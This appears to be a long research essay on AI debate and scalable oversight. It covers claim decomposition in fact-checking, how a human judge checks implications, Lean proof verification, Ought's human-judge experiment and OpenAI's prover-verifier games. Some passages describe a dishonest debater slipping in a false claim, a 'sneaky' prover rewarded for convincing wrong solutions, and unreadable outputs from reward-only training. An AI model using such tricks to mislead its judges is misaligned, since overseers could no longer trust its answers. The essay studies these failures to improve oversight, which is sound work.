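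5. Give people the winning text and have them label a sample of the new photographs. Train a model to imitate them, and use it for the rest.

In practice, people would compare two texts or two labels, since few of us can state such probabilities directly.

Suppose the labellers find the wolf-like text a thousand times as plausible as the white-pixel text, which gives it a lead of about 6.9 in natural logarithms. If both texts fit the labelled photographs equally well, the wolf-like text wins. But if the white-pixel text gave each correct label a probability of 0.9 and the wolf-like text only 0.8, the white-pixel text would gain about 0.118 per photograph and take the lead after 59 photographs. So the data can outweigh what people find plausible, even though nobody has looked at all of it.

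The method turns the lesson of a whole dataset back into a sum. As Christiano notes, the person never has to reason about more than one data point at a time. Two debaters who disagreed about which text fits the data better could therefore halve the dataset until they reached a single photograph. (Adding the terms in this way assumes that the examples are independent of each other once we take *z* as given.)

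The human still has to judge two things. One is what *z* implies about a single case, such as how likely this dog on the grass is to be a husky if huskies are large, fluffy and look like wolves. This is much like an implication statement, and she needs her own eyesight to judge it. The other is whether *z* is plausible. That is easy to judge for a sentence about huskies, but Christiano wants the method to work for texts as large as a library. Two AI systems could then debate what the library implies about a case and quote only short passages to the judge. The library's plausibility is harder to split up, because its sentences may support or contradict each other. The judge, or whatever process helps her, can't just multiply their probabilities and has to consider how they fit together.

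Some knowledge may also be impossible to put into words efficiently, which Barnes considers the biggest problem with using text. Pictures would help with dog breeds, since people are good at vision, but it is much less clear what would help them understand protein folding. She therefore considers replacing the text with a neural network and notes on what its parts detect. A blind labeller could then rely on the detectors for ears, tails and fluffy coats. But the notes might be wrong. Someone could label the snow detector as a husky detector, and that label would fit the training photographs just as well. A person might notice the mistake after seeing that snow alone triggered the "husky" output.

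Barnes describes imitative generalisation as a research proposal with serious open questions. Christiano was excited about it when he published his post, although he thought it might still fail for fundamental philosophical reasons. He later wrote in the comments that *z* would probably have to look a lot like a neural network's weights to compete with the network, and that the method might in some sense only restate the original problem. A reply in *notes on learning the prior* mentions the possibility of restricting a model to acting on knowledge that people can read, which would first require a reliable way to draw out what the model knows. Nobody has yet shown whether a model's knowledge always has a readable form.

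### Claims that change when you take them out of their text

Harth warns that a statement is more than a string of words. Research on automated fact-checking shows how much can go wrong when a program splits a text into strings and checks each separately. The judges in this research are language models, so its results apply to the splitting but not to how well people check the parts.

*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) traces the practice of checking a text claim by claim to FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023. FActScore splits a long text into "atomic facts", short sentences with one piece of information each, and reports the share that the evidence supports. This works for "France is located in Europe" but is harder for "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." A system that shortens the second sentence to "France has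 a population of 64.5 million" loses the date and the exclusion, and may reject a true claim because it finds a different figure. If the system keeps everything in one claim, a wrong year makes the whole claim false, even when the population figure is right.

We can't always tell from a claim whether something is missing. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, give the example "John Smith supports government regulations". This seems complete, but the original sentence was about a podcast on electric vehicles. A fact-checker might find that Smith opposes regulation in healthcare and call the claim false. "The court helped secure Bush's presidency" leaves out the court's name, but this does no harm because only one court could be meant.

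They therefore tested whether missing context changes the verdict. Their program, Claimify, extracted claims from answers by Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot. A model then wrote a fuller version of each claim with as much context as possible, and the system searched for evidence and reached a verdict on both versions. With Google as the search engine, the two verdicts differed for 11.5 per cent of the claims. For another 7.9 per cent, the system found support for both versions, but its evidence for the extracted claim didn't support the fuller version. For example, a search might confirm "Miller has been described as an architect" with a page about a John Miller who designs buildings, when the claim came from a sentence about the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies. The three other programs in the comparison did slightly worse than Claimify.

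#### Where splitting should stop, and whether it helps

Splitting a text also has no natural end. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban", which contains a claim about each state. These in turn contain "at least one state has implemented a plastic bag ban" and even "California exists". In Harth's model, the debate can stop at any claim the judge can verify, so it doesn't need a smallest unit of meaning.

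Sometimes it is better not to split a claim at all. Liu and colleagues gave models short claims together with the relevant evidence. When Qwen3.5-397B, the larger of two models they report on in detail, judged each claim whole, it scored 86.2 out of 100 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. With three ways of splitting the claims, it scored between 81.1 and 85.9. The smaller model scored 87.6 on whole claims and at most 83.5 on split ones. Splitting lowered the scores partly because it made the judgments too strict. A claim failed as soon as the model rejected any part of it, and Ideal Debate is similarly strict.

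This is weak evidence that good decompositions don't exist. The setting favoured whole claims because the models already had the evidence, and a program chose the splits without knowing which parts the checker would find hard. Better splitting also recovered much of the loss. Liu and colleagues' own method, which keeps the core of a claim separate but attaches details such as the date to it, did best of the three. With the larger model, it scored 4.8 points higher than a method that used bare triples of subject, relation and object.

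#### The part that fact-checkers leave out

A program that checks only atomic facts leaves out the implication statement. Metropolitansky and Larson test what they call entailment, and 99 per cent of Claimify's claims pass. But they test whether the parts must be true if the text is true, whereas a debate judge needs to know whether the text must be true if the parts are. "California exists" would pass their test, even though it contains no information about plastic bags.

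A claim can be false even when every value in it is correct. *When Verification Fails* (2026) instructed a model to write false claims about clinical trials, tables and charts while keeping every observed value correct. The error had to be in how the claim combined the values, so that no single number or sentence could refute it. A program that looked up each value separately would miss the error.

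Omissions are a related problem. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), a study of discussions between language models, points out that facts can mislead once their caveats or conditions have dropped out. Even a complete set of true facts can suggest something false. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (2026) discusses a sentence in which John and Marilyn have a fight and break up. If John had decided to leave before the fight, the sentence is compatible with the facts but misleading. In Ideal Debate, the remedy is to state the suggestion as a claim, "the fight led to the break-up". The second debater can then point to the implication statement, and the judge can ask whether the order of events shows this.

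*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, calls the evidence on splitting claims mixed. No criterion in the literature it covers guarantees that splitting a claim into atoms preserves truth. Harth's explanations preserve truth only because they include the implication statement, which the judge may also have to verify.

A debater can often supply the context that a claim is missing. Programs that try to do this sometimes fail, because they have to infer what someone else's text means. One possible output in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) is "Cannot be decontextualized", and *DecMetrics* (2025) warns that restoring context can introduce new errors. An outsider may be unable to tell who "they" are in "They will update the policy next year", but a debater who wrote the sentence can explain. The added context makes the statement longer,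 and the judge may find it harder to check.

Arithmetic claims are the easiest to break down. *SoK* cites VeriFin, a system that links financial claims to filed data and passes them to a program that tests logical and arithmetic constraints. VeriFin accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while the comparison systems accepted between 6 and 92.

### When weighing the parts is the judgement

Fact-checking programs can discard what they can't check. *DecMetrics* allows a checker to ignore "Betacyanin is like a superhero cape" because nobody can prove it true or false. Metropolitansky and Larson would keep the numbers in "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes" and leave out "iconic". A debate judge often can't discard the uncheckable part, because the judge has to decide whether a plan is wise or a report is good.

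Suppose someone asks which of two flats she should rent. One costs $150 a month more, saves her twenty minutes on the way to work and has a balcony, but is on a noisier street. She can check each of these facts. The implication statement is that, given these facts, she should take the more expensive flat. To judge that statement, she still has to weigh the shorter commute and the balcony against the higher rent and the noise, so listing the facts has hardly made her decision easier.

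Sometimes one consideration outweighs everything else. If she can't afford the extra $150, she doesn't have to decide how much she likes balconies. In the holiday debate, the passport would have settled the question if it could not have arrived in time. Debaters have good reason to look for such considerations.

When no single feature settles the choice, the first debater can try to state the weight of each feature as a premise. "A shorter trip to work is worth $100 a month to you" is a smaller judgement than the choice between the flats, and the judge can check it by imagining two flats that differ only in the length of the trip. Once each feature has a weight, she can check the implication statement by adding the weights.

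This only works if the values add up. She might love a balcony on a quiet street but never use one above a busy road, so a balcony would have no fixed weight. The debater can add a premise about how balconies and noise interact, but the number of such premises can grow quickly. Ten yes-or-no features need ten weights, plus 45 more if every pair can interact, and there are 1,024 possible combinations. If her preference could depend in any way on the full combination, judgements about single features or smaller groups would not determine it, and no debater, however capable, could break the claim down this way.

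Other kinds of explanation might still help. The debater could point out that she has lived on three noisy streets and moved away from each within a year. This is evidence about what she would think of the flat after living there, though it doesn't split up her values. She would still have to decide whether her past experience applies to this flat.

The first debater may also not need to split a judgement that the judge can make directly. Most people can tell which of two paragraphs is clearer without scoring each on word choice and sentence length, and a list of scores might make them less accurate. So a debate about a short text can reasonably end with "this paragraph is clearer than that one". But if the judge has to compare two 600-page plans for the economy, she can't keep everything in mind at once. The debaters can summarise the plans for her, but then she has to trust that the summaries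 include everything that would have changed her mind. The second debater can dispute that too, and to settle the dispute, someone has to judge how much the omitted parts matter to the whole plan.

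## When can a person check that premises imply a conclusion?

Suppose a concert ends at 22:30, the walk to the station takes 25 minutes, and the timetable lists a train home at 23:10. A visitor concludes that she can take the train home after the concert. She checks that this follows by adding 25 minutes to 22:30, which gives 22:55, a quarter of an hour before the train leaves.

Even an inference this easy can fail. If the concert is on a Sunday and the 23:10 runs only on weekdays, all three premises are true but the conclusion is false. She can add up the times correctly and still miss this, because none of the premises mentions the day. So one condition for a reliable check is that the explanation includes every premise the conclusion needs.

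Another condition is that the judge doesn't have to consider too many premises together. The number of premises matters less than how they interact. If twelve colleagues are each free on Tuesday, all twelve can meet on Tuesday, and she can check this one name at a time. She would find it harder to check that four rules about who may sit next to whom leave only one possible seating plan for six guests, because she has to apply all four rules to every plan.

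She must also know the terms or be able to look them up. She can understand a symbol next to the 23:10 if the timetable explains it in one line. But if a definition contains three more unfamiliar terms, she has to look those up too, and may have to learn the subject.

### Hiding complexity

The visitor needs to know that the walk takes 25 minutes, but not which streets it follows. Harth thinks that good decompositions hide as much complexity as possible in this way. If you think about a chess position for an hour, you may learn many things you couldn't summarise for anyone. But when you work out how good one bishop move is, the result may be that the move is terrible, and you can forget how you found out.

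He compares this to a software project of 900,000 lines. If every programmer had to understand the whole project, the work would grow much faster than the number of lines. But if the project has three parts that interact only in a few well-defined ways, each team can write its 300,000 lines almost as if they were a separate project. It needs to know only the interfaces, which are short descriptions of how its part has to work with the others. Harth admits that real projects seldom split this well and that finding the split is part of the work.

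A premise in an explanation works like an interface. The judge can use it without knowing why it is true, as long as it contains everything about the hidden part that affects the conclusion. One of Harth's readers doubted that people can usually write such premises. Programmers get by with the rule that Python code runs the same on Windows and Mac because they also know many exceptions, such as file paths, and think of them when one matters. Someone who knows only the rule can't do this. The reader compared Factored Cognition to a team meeting where you present your report and leave, so you can't object when the others discuss an idea you know won't work. Harth agreed that this was a problem but thought it might be solvable.

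Debate handles this somewhat better, since the second debater hears the whole discussion and can dispute the Python rule if the program uses file paths. The judge then has to check the rule itself, and the first debater may have to reveal the details it had hidden.

### Does following an argument need only a fixed set of skills?

A judge can't learn much during a debate, so it matters whether harder questions will require skills she doesn't have. Harth thinks they may not, because understanding arguments seems to require only a bounded set of skills. He doesn't think this holds for finding arguments, which is one reason he is more hopeful about debate than about HCH.

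He supports the claim with formal logic, where a judge who knows a proof system's rules can check any step of a proof in that system. Some systems need only a few rules, such as inferring "B" from "A" and "if A, then B".

This argument works well for proofs written out in full, but it limits only the kinds of step the judge must know how to check. The amount she has to read to check a step can still grow without limit. In this rule, A might be a formula that fills a page, and she would have to make sure that both copies of it are the same. Naming the formula would shorten the step, but she would need the definition whenever a step depended on what the name stands for.

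Formal logic also covers only arguments whose premises guarantee the conclusion. The rent, commute and noise of the two flats don't guarantee that one is the better choice. Adding a premise that these facts imply the conclusion would make the argument valid, but the judge would still have to decide whether they do.

Harth also supports his claim by pointing out that people do learn to follow mathematical proofs. But this usually takes years of study, and they have to learn new concepts when they change fields. His claim is most plausible if a debater can explain these concepts to the judge as they come up, or arrange the proof so that she rarely needs them. Harth tries to show that this is possible with an exercise from linear algebra.

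### One proof as seven claims

The exercise is to prove that no operator *T* on **R**⁷ makes *T*² + *T* + *I* nilpotent. A vector in **R**⁷ is a list of seven real numbers. An operator maps each vector to a vector in **R**⁷ and preserves addition and scaling, so doubling the input doubles the output. *T*² means applying *T* twice, and *I* leaves every vector unchanged. An operator is nilpotent if applying it enough times turns every vector into the zero vector.

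The proof also uses eigenvectors. An eigenvector of *T* is a non-zero vector *v* that *T* rescales, so *Tv* = λ*v* for some number λ, called its eigenvalue. Harth splits his proof into seven claims, and the judge would have to verify only one of them.

| Claim | What the judge needs to check it |
|---|---|
| 1. *T* has a real eigenvalue λ with an eigenvector *v*, which is not the zero vector | A theorem she can look up: every operator on a real space of odd dimension has an eigenvalue |
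| 2. (*T*² + *T* + *I*)*v* = (λ² + λ + 1)*v* | The meaning of "operator" and "eigenvector" |
| 3. λ² + λ + 1 = (λ + ½)² + ¾ | School algebra |
| 4. If α = (λ + ½)² + ¾, then α > 0 | The fact that squares are never negative |
| 5. Claims 2 to 4 imply that (*T*² + *T* + *I*)*v* = α*v* > 0 | Substituting one expression for another |
| 6. Claim 5 implies that (*T*² + *T* + *I*)ᵏ*v* = αᵏ*v* > 0 for every natural number *k* | Powers, and the fact that operators respect scaling |
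| 7. Claims 1 to 6 imply that *T*² + *T* + *I* is not nilpotent | The meaning of "nilpotent" |

Someone who has never heard of eigenvectors can verify claim 3 by multiplying out the square. Claim 2 takes a little more explanation. Since *Tv* = λ*v*, applying *T* again gives *T*²*v* = λ²*v*, and *Iv* is just *v*, so the three terms add up to (λ² + λ + 1)*v*. The judge has to trust a textbook for claim 1 but doesn't need to know why the theorem is true. Only claim 1 depends on the seven, and any other odd number would do.

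Harth has split a proof that most people wouldn't understand into parts, most of which they can understand. But claim 5 is false as he wrote it.

#### The missing premise in claim 5

The condition "greater than 0" is wrong for α*v*, which is a vector whose seven entries could include both positive and negative numbers. The proof only needs α*v* to be different from the zero vector. Harth's original solution correctly has "≠ 0" here, so he introduced the mistake when he turned the proof into a list of claims.

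Even with "≠ 0", claim 5 does not follow from claims 2 to 4. If *v* were the zero vector, all three would be true, but α*v* would be zero. Claim 1 rules this out, but claim 5 doesn't cite it. Once we add claim 1 as a premise, claim 5 follows. Claim 6 then follows from claim 5 alone, because if α*v* is not zero, neither α nor *v* is zero, so αᵏ*v* isn't zero either.

The gap does no harm here because claim 1 is true and on the list, but it is easy to overlook. The judge sees a substitution and a positive number, and if she remembers that eigenvectors are never zero, she may supply the missing premise without noticing. In a slightly different exercise, the same gap can hide a false result.

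Such an operator does exist in six dimensions. If the space is divided into three planes, one example is the operator *T* that rotates each plane by 120 degrees. A vector in any of these planes and its rotations by 120 and 240 degrees add up to zero, so *T*² + *T* + *I* sends every vector to zero and is therefore nilpotent. *T* also has no eigenvectors, so claim 1 is false.

But a dishonest debater could replace claim 1 with "there are a number λ and a vector *v* such that *Tv* = λ*v*", which is true because *v* can be zero. Claims 2 to 4 are then true, and so are the inferences in claims 6 and 7 once "> 0" is changed to "≠ 0". Claim 5 is the only false statement on the list, and a judge might approve it in seconds.

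#### The same proof as three claims

Harth thinks the following grouping is better:

1. *T* has an eigenvalue λ with a non-zero eigenvector *v*, as before.
2. There is a positive number α such that (*T*² + *T* + *I*)*v* = α*v*.
3. Claims 1 and 2 imply that *T*² + *T* + *I* is not nilpotent.

If the second debater disputes claim 2, the old claims 2 to 5 become its explanation. The old claim 6 helps explain claim 3. In this version, a judge who checks claim 3 needs to know that α is positive and what it does to *v*, but not how the first debater constructed it, so the judge never sees (λ + ½)² + ¾. A judge who checks claim 2 can ignore nilpotent operators.

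Claim 3 is harder than any of the steps it replaces, because the judge has to apply the operator repeatedly in her head and then see why the result matters. If she can't, the first debater can explain further. But she has only two premises to consider, and they include everything she needs.

The regrouping also removes the error in claim 5. Claim 2 needs only the equation and a positive α, so it holds whether or not *v* is zero. Claim 3 needs a non-zero *v*, and it cites claim 1. With fewer premises and a clearer purpose for each, a judge can more easily ask what would happen if one were missing. Replacing *v* with zero is a good test, and a judge can learn to try such extreme cases routinely.

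### Many small checks or one large check

Unlike the judge in Harth's model, who has a sharp limit, real people become less reliable gradually. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) therefore gives each check a probability that the person carries it out correctly. In its setting, a language model makes a claim and supplies details on request, and a person with limited time decides whether to accept the claim without hearing from a second debater.

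Their main example is a conference schedule that supposedly has no conflicts. The organiser lists everything this requires, such as that no speaker has two sessions at the same time, and draws one requirement at random. If Lee gives a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and joins a panel at 10:15, the organiser can find the conflict by comparing two entries. She rejects the schedule at the first failed check and accepts it after a certain number of passes. Three numbers describe each check:

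- *q* is the highest chance that a false claim passes if she carries out the check correctly. With *J* requirements and a random draw, *q* = 1 − 1/*J*, since a faulty schedule violates at least one of them.
- *c* is the lowest chance that she carries out the check correctly.
- *a* is the lowest chance that an honest model gives her the information she needs.

A false claim is sure to fail only if the check would expose the fault and she makes no mistake. The chance that it passes is therefore at most

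*q̄* = 1 − *c*(1 − *q*).

After *n* checks, the chance of accepting a false claim is at most *q̄*₁ × … × *q̄*ₙ, and the chance of accepting a true one is at least *a*₁*c*₁ × … × *a*ₙ*c*ₙ. The first bound holds even if the model adapts its answers to deceive the judge.

Both products shrink as *n* grows, so with more checks she is less likely to accept a false claim but more likely to reject a true one. In one of the paper's examples, *q* is 0.2, and *c* starts at 0.985 and falls by 0.001 with each check. If she wants to accept at most 10 per cent of false claims and reject at most 20 per cent of true ones, she can do anywhere from 2 to 11 checks.

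#### Effort, load and expertise

The paper then models where *c* comes from:

*c* = *f*(*e*, ξ) × exp(−ℓ / *r*(ξ)).

The effort she spends on the check is *e*, and ξ is her expertise and tools. The load ℓ is the amount of material, including context, that she has to read and keep in mind. The function *f* rises with effort and expertise but never exceeds 1. Because *r* rises with expertise, the same load does less harm to an expert. A limit on the number of checks represents fatigue.

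Under the formula, splitting a check isn't enough by itself, because the loads add up when we multiply the reliabilities of the parts. If a check with load 0.20 becomes five checks with load 0.04, the total is still 0.20, and the judge has less effort to spend on each. Splitting improves her chance of getting every check right only if the parts have a lower total load than the whole, by enough to make up for the reduced effort per check. This can happen if each part lets her ignore most of the material, but not if she has to reread all the context each time.

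Zhang and colleagues give an example where splitting does help. A model gives **C** as the product of two 20 × 20 matrices, **A** and **B**. The person can multiply the matrices herself and compare the result with **C**. A shorter test is to pick a random column *t* of zeros and ones, compute **B***t* and then **A**(**B***t*), and compare the result with **C***t*. If **C** is wrong, this test exposes the error at least half the time.

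The targets are at most a 5 per cent chance of accepting a wrong product and at most a 10 per cent chance of rejecting a correct one. Full multiplication would expose any error if done correctly, but the person is assumed to do it correctly only 93.8 per cent of the time, so the bound on accepting a wrong product is 6.2 per cent. Five of the shorter tests take the same total effort, lower this bound to 3.3 per cent, and still accept a correct product at least 91.1 per cent of the time. With four tests, the chance of accepting a wrong product could exceed 5 per cent, and with six, the chance of rejecting a correct one could exceed 10 per cent.

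The example depends heavily on the numbers they chose. The full multiplication would also meet both targets if its load were 0.10 instead of 0.20. They present the model as an illustration and haven't tested it on people. The guarantees also need a value of *c* that holds for every possible answer, including accurate answers presented confusingly. Experiments usually measure a person's average success rate, which could be much higher than this value.

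They also ran simulations in which a second language model did the checking, without the theory's fixed checks and thresholds. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 15 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's wrong initial answers unchanged, and 67 per cent of the correct ones. On the harder questions of Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 32 per cent of the wrong answers and 25 per cent of the correct ones. They suggest that the checker may have lacked the knowledge to check difficult claims and challenged only those it partly understood. If so, asking more questions wouldn't have helped much.

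#### What random checking costs

Suppose a schedule violates exactly one of its 20 requirements. Checking one requirement at random misses the fault with probability 0.95. The chance that 58 independent checks all miss it is 0.95⁵⁸, or 5.1 per cent. The organiser needs 59 checks to get below 5 per cent (to 4.8 per cent), almost three times the number of requirements, because she draws some of them repeatedly and others not at all.

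Now suppose the schedule is fine, but she wrongly fails 1 per cent of the checks that should pass. The schedule then passes all 59 with probability 0.99⁵⁹, or about 55 per cent, so she rejects almost half of all good schedules.

She would do better to check each requirement once. A strong opponent who points her to the violated requirement would save her even more work. The table assumes that she always recognises the fault when she looks at it.

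| Method | Checks | Chance of missing the fault | Chance that a sound schedule survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draws | 59 | 4.8% | 55% |
| Each requirement once | 20 | 0% | 82% |
| One requirement chosen by a strong opponent | 1 | 0% | 99% |

This is a strong argument for debate, but the last method relies entirely on one judgement. If the judge overlooks the fault 10 per cent of the time when she looks straight at it, the second and third methods both miss it 10 per cent of the time. With random draws, she can bring the chance of missing it back below 5 per cent by doing 66 checks instead of 59, as long as she has a fresh chance of noticing the fault each time she draws it. If she overlooks it because she has misunderstood what counts as a conflict, drawing it again won't help.

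All three methods also assume that the list is complete. In Zhang and colleagues' example, a schedule of ten sessions has 100 requirements: an availability check for each session, and a room check and a speaker check for each of the 45 pairs of sessions. An organiser who forgot the room checks could check the other 55 requirements correctly and still accept a schedule with two sessions in the same room at the same time. Checking individual requirements does not verify the implication statement "If all these requirements hold, there are no conflicts."

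### When a machine checks the inference

In mathematics, a proof assistant can check inferences in place of a person. Lean, one of the most widely used, is a programming language in which people or AI systems can write definitions, theorems and proofs. A small part of the software, the kernel, checks that each step follows from the axioms by fixed rules. The kernel would have rejected claim 5 in Harth's list, because the claim doesn't follow without the missing premise.

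A proof assistant can also check proofs that are too long for any person to check. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, he found it with the company's model Claude, and the proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code. A day later, the non-profit that develops Lean said it had run the code through the checker and had "full confidence" in the proof.

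Lean can have bugs. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, mentions one that affected its soundness, the guarantee that it accepts only valid proofs. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to appear in every version. For most proofs, a more serious question is whether the code states the theorem people wanted to prove.

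#### Does the formal statement match the intended one?

Small differences can change a theorem. In Lean, the natural numbers include 0, as *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) points out, so a theorem about positive integers needs the extra condition 0 < *n*. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives a less obvious example, the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. (In the real numbers, a compact set is bounded and contains its boundary points.) A correct version in Lean has to add that the set isn't empty, since the empty set is compact but has no point where a function could attain a maximum.

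This resembles Harth's missing condition that *v* is not zero, and Lean protects us from it in the same way. Without the condition, the theorem is false, so nobody can prove it. The second mistake in the example is more dangerous because it leaves the theorem true. The correct version says that there is one point *x* at which the function is at least as large as at every point *y*. Swapping the order gives "for every *y*, there is an *x* at which the function is at least as large as at *y*," which is trivial, since we can choose *x* = *y*. Lean will accept a proof of this version, and someone who sees only that the proof passed can't tell which theorem it proves.

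The original text may also be wrong. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) collected 227 statements from four university textbooks to test how well AI systems translate them into Lean. It flags 18 as either false as written or missing context that was lost when they were extracted. A translator can keep the mistake, in which case the statement may have no proof, or correct it and prove something the book doesn't claim.

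Several research groups use language models to compare the two versions. The instructions in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) tell a model to judge whether the objects and hypotheses match, regardless of whether the theorem is true or has a proof, and to read the definitions behind the formal statement, because a familiar name may have an unfamiliar meaning. *FaithSieve* (2026) applies a similar test to single steps of a proof. Its model gives separate scores for several aspects, including whether the objects are the same and whether the implication runs in the right direction. A step fails if any critical score is too low, even if the total is high. These checks can help a person find mismatches, but they make that person depend on another model's judgement.

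#### The AI-written proofs of 2026

The question became pressing on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 papers written by one of its models. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the company provides Lean versions of many of the proofs. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) put the share of results with a complete Lean proof at 42 per cent and noted, four days after the release, that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. In mid-November, Xena reported that people had still not systematically run the tests it recommends for AI-written Lean code.

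In some cases, the comparison is manageable. One of the papers takes 199 pages to prove that a certain region contains no zeros of the zeta function, the function that the Riemann hypothesis is about. Leech and colleagues report that its formal statement is nine lines long and uses the definition of the zeta function from Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematics library, which leaves little room for tricks. A mathematician who only wants to know whether the result is true can ignore the 199 pages, but she has to understand the nine lines and trust or check the definitions they use. The same applies to the 17 million lines on the Riemann hypothesis. According to News Maven's *17 million lines of code to solve a 167-year-old enigma*, the Lean community reported that the formal theorem matched the standard statement.

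If she wants to know whether the paper's argument is right, she also has to compare it with the Lean proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, distinguish between finding some Lean proof of a theorem and faithfully translating a particular written proof. An AI system can do the first by changing the argument until Lean accepts it. They found that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, does not correspond to the proof in the accompanying paper. Hansen still thinks the code contains a solution to the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, Lean has confirmed the theorem but not the written proof.

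Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any computational problem, including the halting problem (deciding whether a program will ever stop). This rules out a program that translates every text faithfully, but a mathematician can still compare nine lines with a theorem she knows well.

Debaters could help her with the comparison. An opponent who thinks that a translation is wrong can look for a case in which the two versions differ, such as *n* = 0 or the empty set, and she then only has to decide whether the original was meant to cover that case. For the theorem about maxima, it could give her the function *f*(*x*) = *x* on the numbers strictly between 0 and 1. This function has no maximum there, because for any number below 1 there is a larger one that is also below 1. But the swapped version is still true, because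 for every *y* there is an *x* at which the function is at least as large, namely *y* itself. She can see from this case that the swapped version doesn't mean that a function attains its maximum. If the opponent finds no such case, she has to judge for herself whether the two statements mean the same thing.

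## What have experiments with human judges found?

The formulas of Zhang and colleagues depend on how reliably a person carries out a check, which only experiments with people can measure. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) reported an early experiment close to the judge's task in Ideal Debate. Participants saw a single step of an argument, without the rest, and were asked how likely it was to be valid.

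### One step at a time

The arguments were about film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert, an Ought employee who had read one whole review, wrote a claim about it that was very likely true or very likely false, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert then supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with short quotations, even if the claim was false. A second expert chose quotations that counted against each step.

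Some participants saw the main claim with its subclaims and estimated how likely the claim was if all the subclaims were true. In Harth's terms, they were judging an implication statement. Others saw one subclaim with the quotations for and against it, and estimated how likely the subclaim was to be true.

At least four people judged each step, and Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed. This is roughly what would happen in Ideal Debate if the second debater always pointed to the step the judge finds least convincing.

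Ought collected 2,722 judgements on 49 arguments, which had 207 steps in total in their longest version. People who saw only the main claim gave a median estimate of 50 per cent for both true and false claims, so they were guessing. With subclaims and quotations, the procedure accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only 1 of the 25 false ones, so it was right 69 per cent of the time. A simpler version, with quotations but no subclaims, was right 65 per cent of the time. Ought doesn't treat this difference as evidence that adding subclaims helped.

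The result of one false claim accepted in 25 depends on a setting that Ought chose after seeing the data. A step passed if the 1st percentile of its estimates was above 23 per cent. Each step had seven or eight estimates on average, so the 1st percentile was nearly the lowest estimate, and a single sceptic could reject the whole argument. With the median estimate and a threshold of 75 per cent, accuracy fell to 55 per cent, and four in ten of the accepted claims were false.

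The verdicts were so sensitive because people disagreed widely about the same step. They also tended to believe what they read. For most steps, the average estimate was above 50 per cent, even when the expert had written the claim to be false. This bias towards belief harms Ideal Debate more than a bias towards doubt would.

#### Which errors people missed

Ought examined nine false claims that were accepted under a middling setting. In eight of them, judges had failed to notice that a piece of evidence was missing. One claim was that a reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims said that the reviewer emphasised the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. But the reviewer was actually excited about the film's artistic take on history, and no subclaim connected the excitement to the politics.

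Claim 5 in Harth's proof has the same kind of gap. In Ought's experiment, the opponent couldn't help because it could only quote from the review, and no quotation shows that evidence is absent. In Ideal Debate, the second debater could point to the implication but couldn't say what was wrong with it either. Ought suggested letting the opponent make its own claims.

Other errors came from missing context. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called them "rich kids" and "slumming brats", by which the reviewer meant immature adults. Clues to their age, such as one having graduated from college, were scattered through the review, and the opponent had only 200 characters.

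The procedure also rejected twelve true claims. Mistakes by the experts who built the arguments contributed to eight of these. In six cases the evidence was indirect, as when a reviewer spends a paragraph on scenes that make a film sound good but never says that it is. A few short quotations can't convey that impression, so these rejections came partly from splitting up the argument rather than from the people who checked the parts.

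The experiment was exploratory. The experts knew its purpose and wrote claims that suited small arguments, and some participants judged several steps of the same argument. I would not read much into the exact percentages, but these limitations don't easily explain the disagreement between judges. Ideal Debate has one judge, and in this experiment the verdict on a step often depended on who judged it.

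### Solutions written to be easy to check

A judge might do better if the writer made the argument easier to check, but adding an explanation doesn't necessarily do that. In a 2024 fact-checking study by Si and colleagues, which Zhang and colleagues cite, explanations from a language model made people faster but also led them to accept convincing wrong answers.

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried to train a model to solve grade-school maths problems in a way that people can check. Human contractors had 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was correct. They could do this reliably for a model that had learned from human-written mathematics and had no further training.

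The researchers then rewarded the model only for correct final answers. It solved more problems, but it started to solve each one in several ways within the same answer, and its text eventually became mostly unintelligible. The contractors became slower and less accurate, mainly on problems that the model often got wrong, where checking matters most.

The alternative was to train the model, called the prover, against a much smaller one, the verifier:

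1. The verifier learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
2. In its "helpful" role, the prover earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing.
3. In its "sneaky" role, the same prover earns a reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier finds convincing.
4. A new verifier learns from both kinds of solution, and the next round begins.

Over successive rounds, the contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions. By the end, they judged them as well as they had judged the original model's solutions, although the helpful prover solved many more problems. Although no person had taken part in the training, the changes that helped a small model judge solutions also helped people judge them.

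A verifier with about a thousandth of the prover's computing power worked well, but training became unstable with one ten times smaller. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read.

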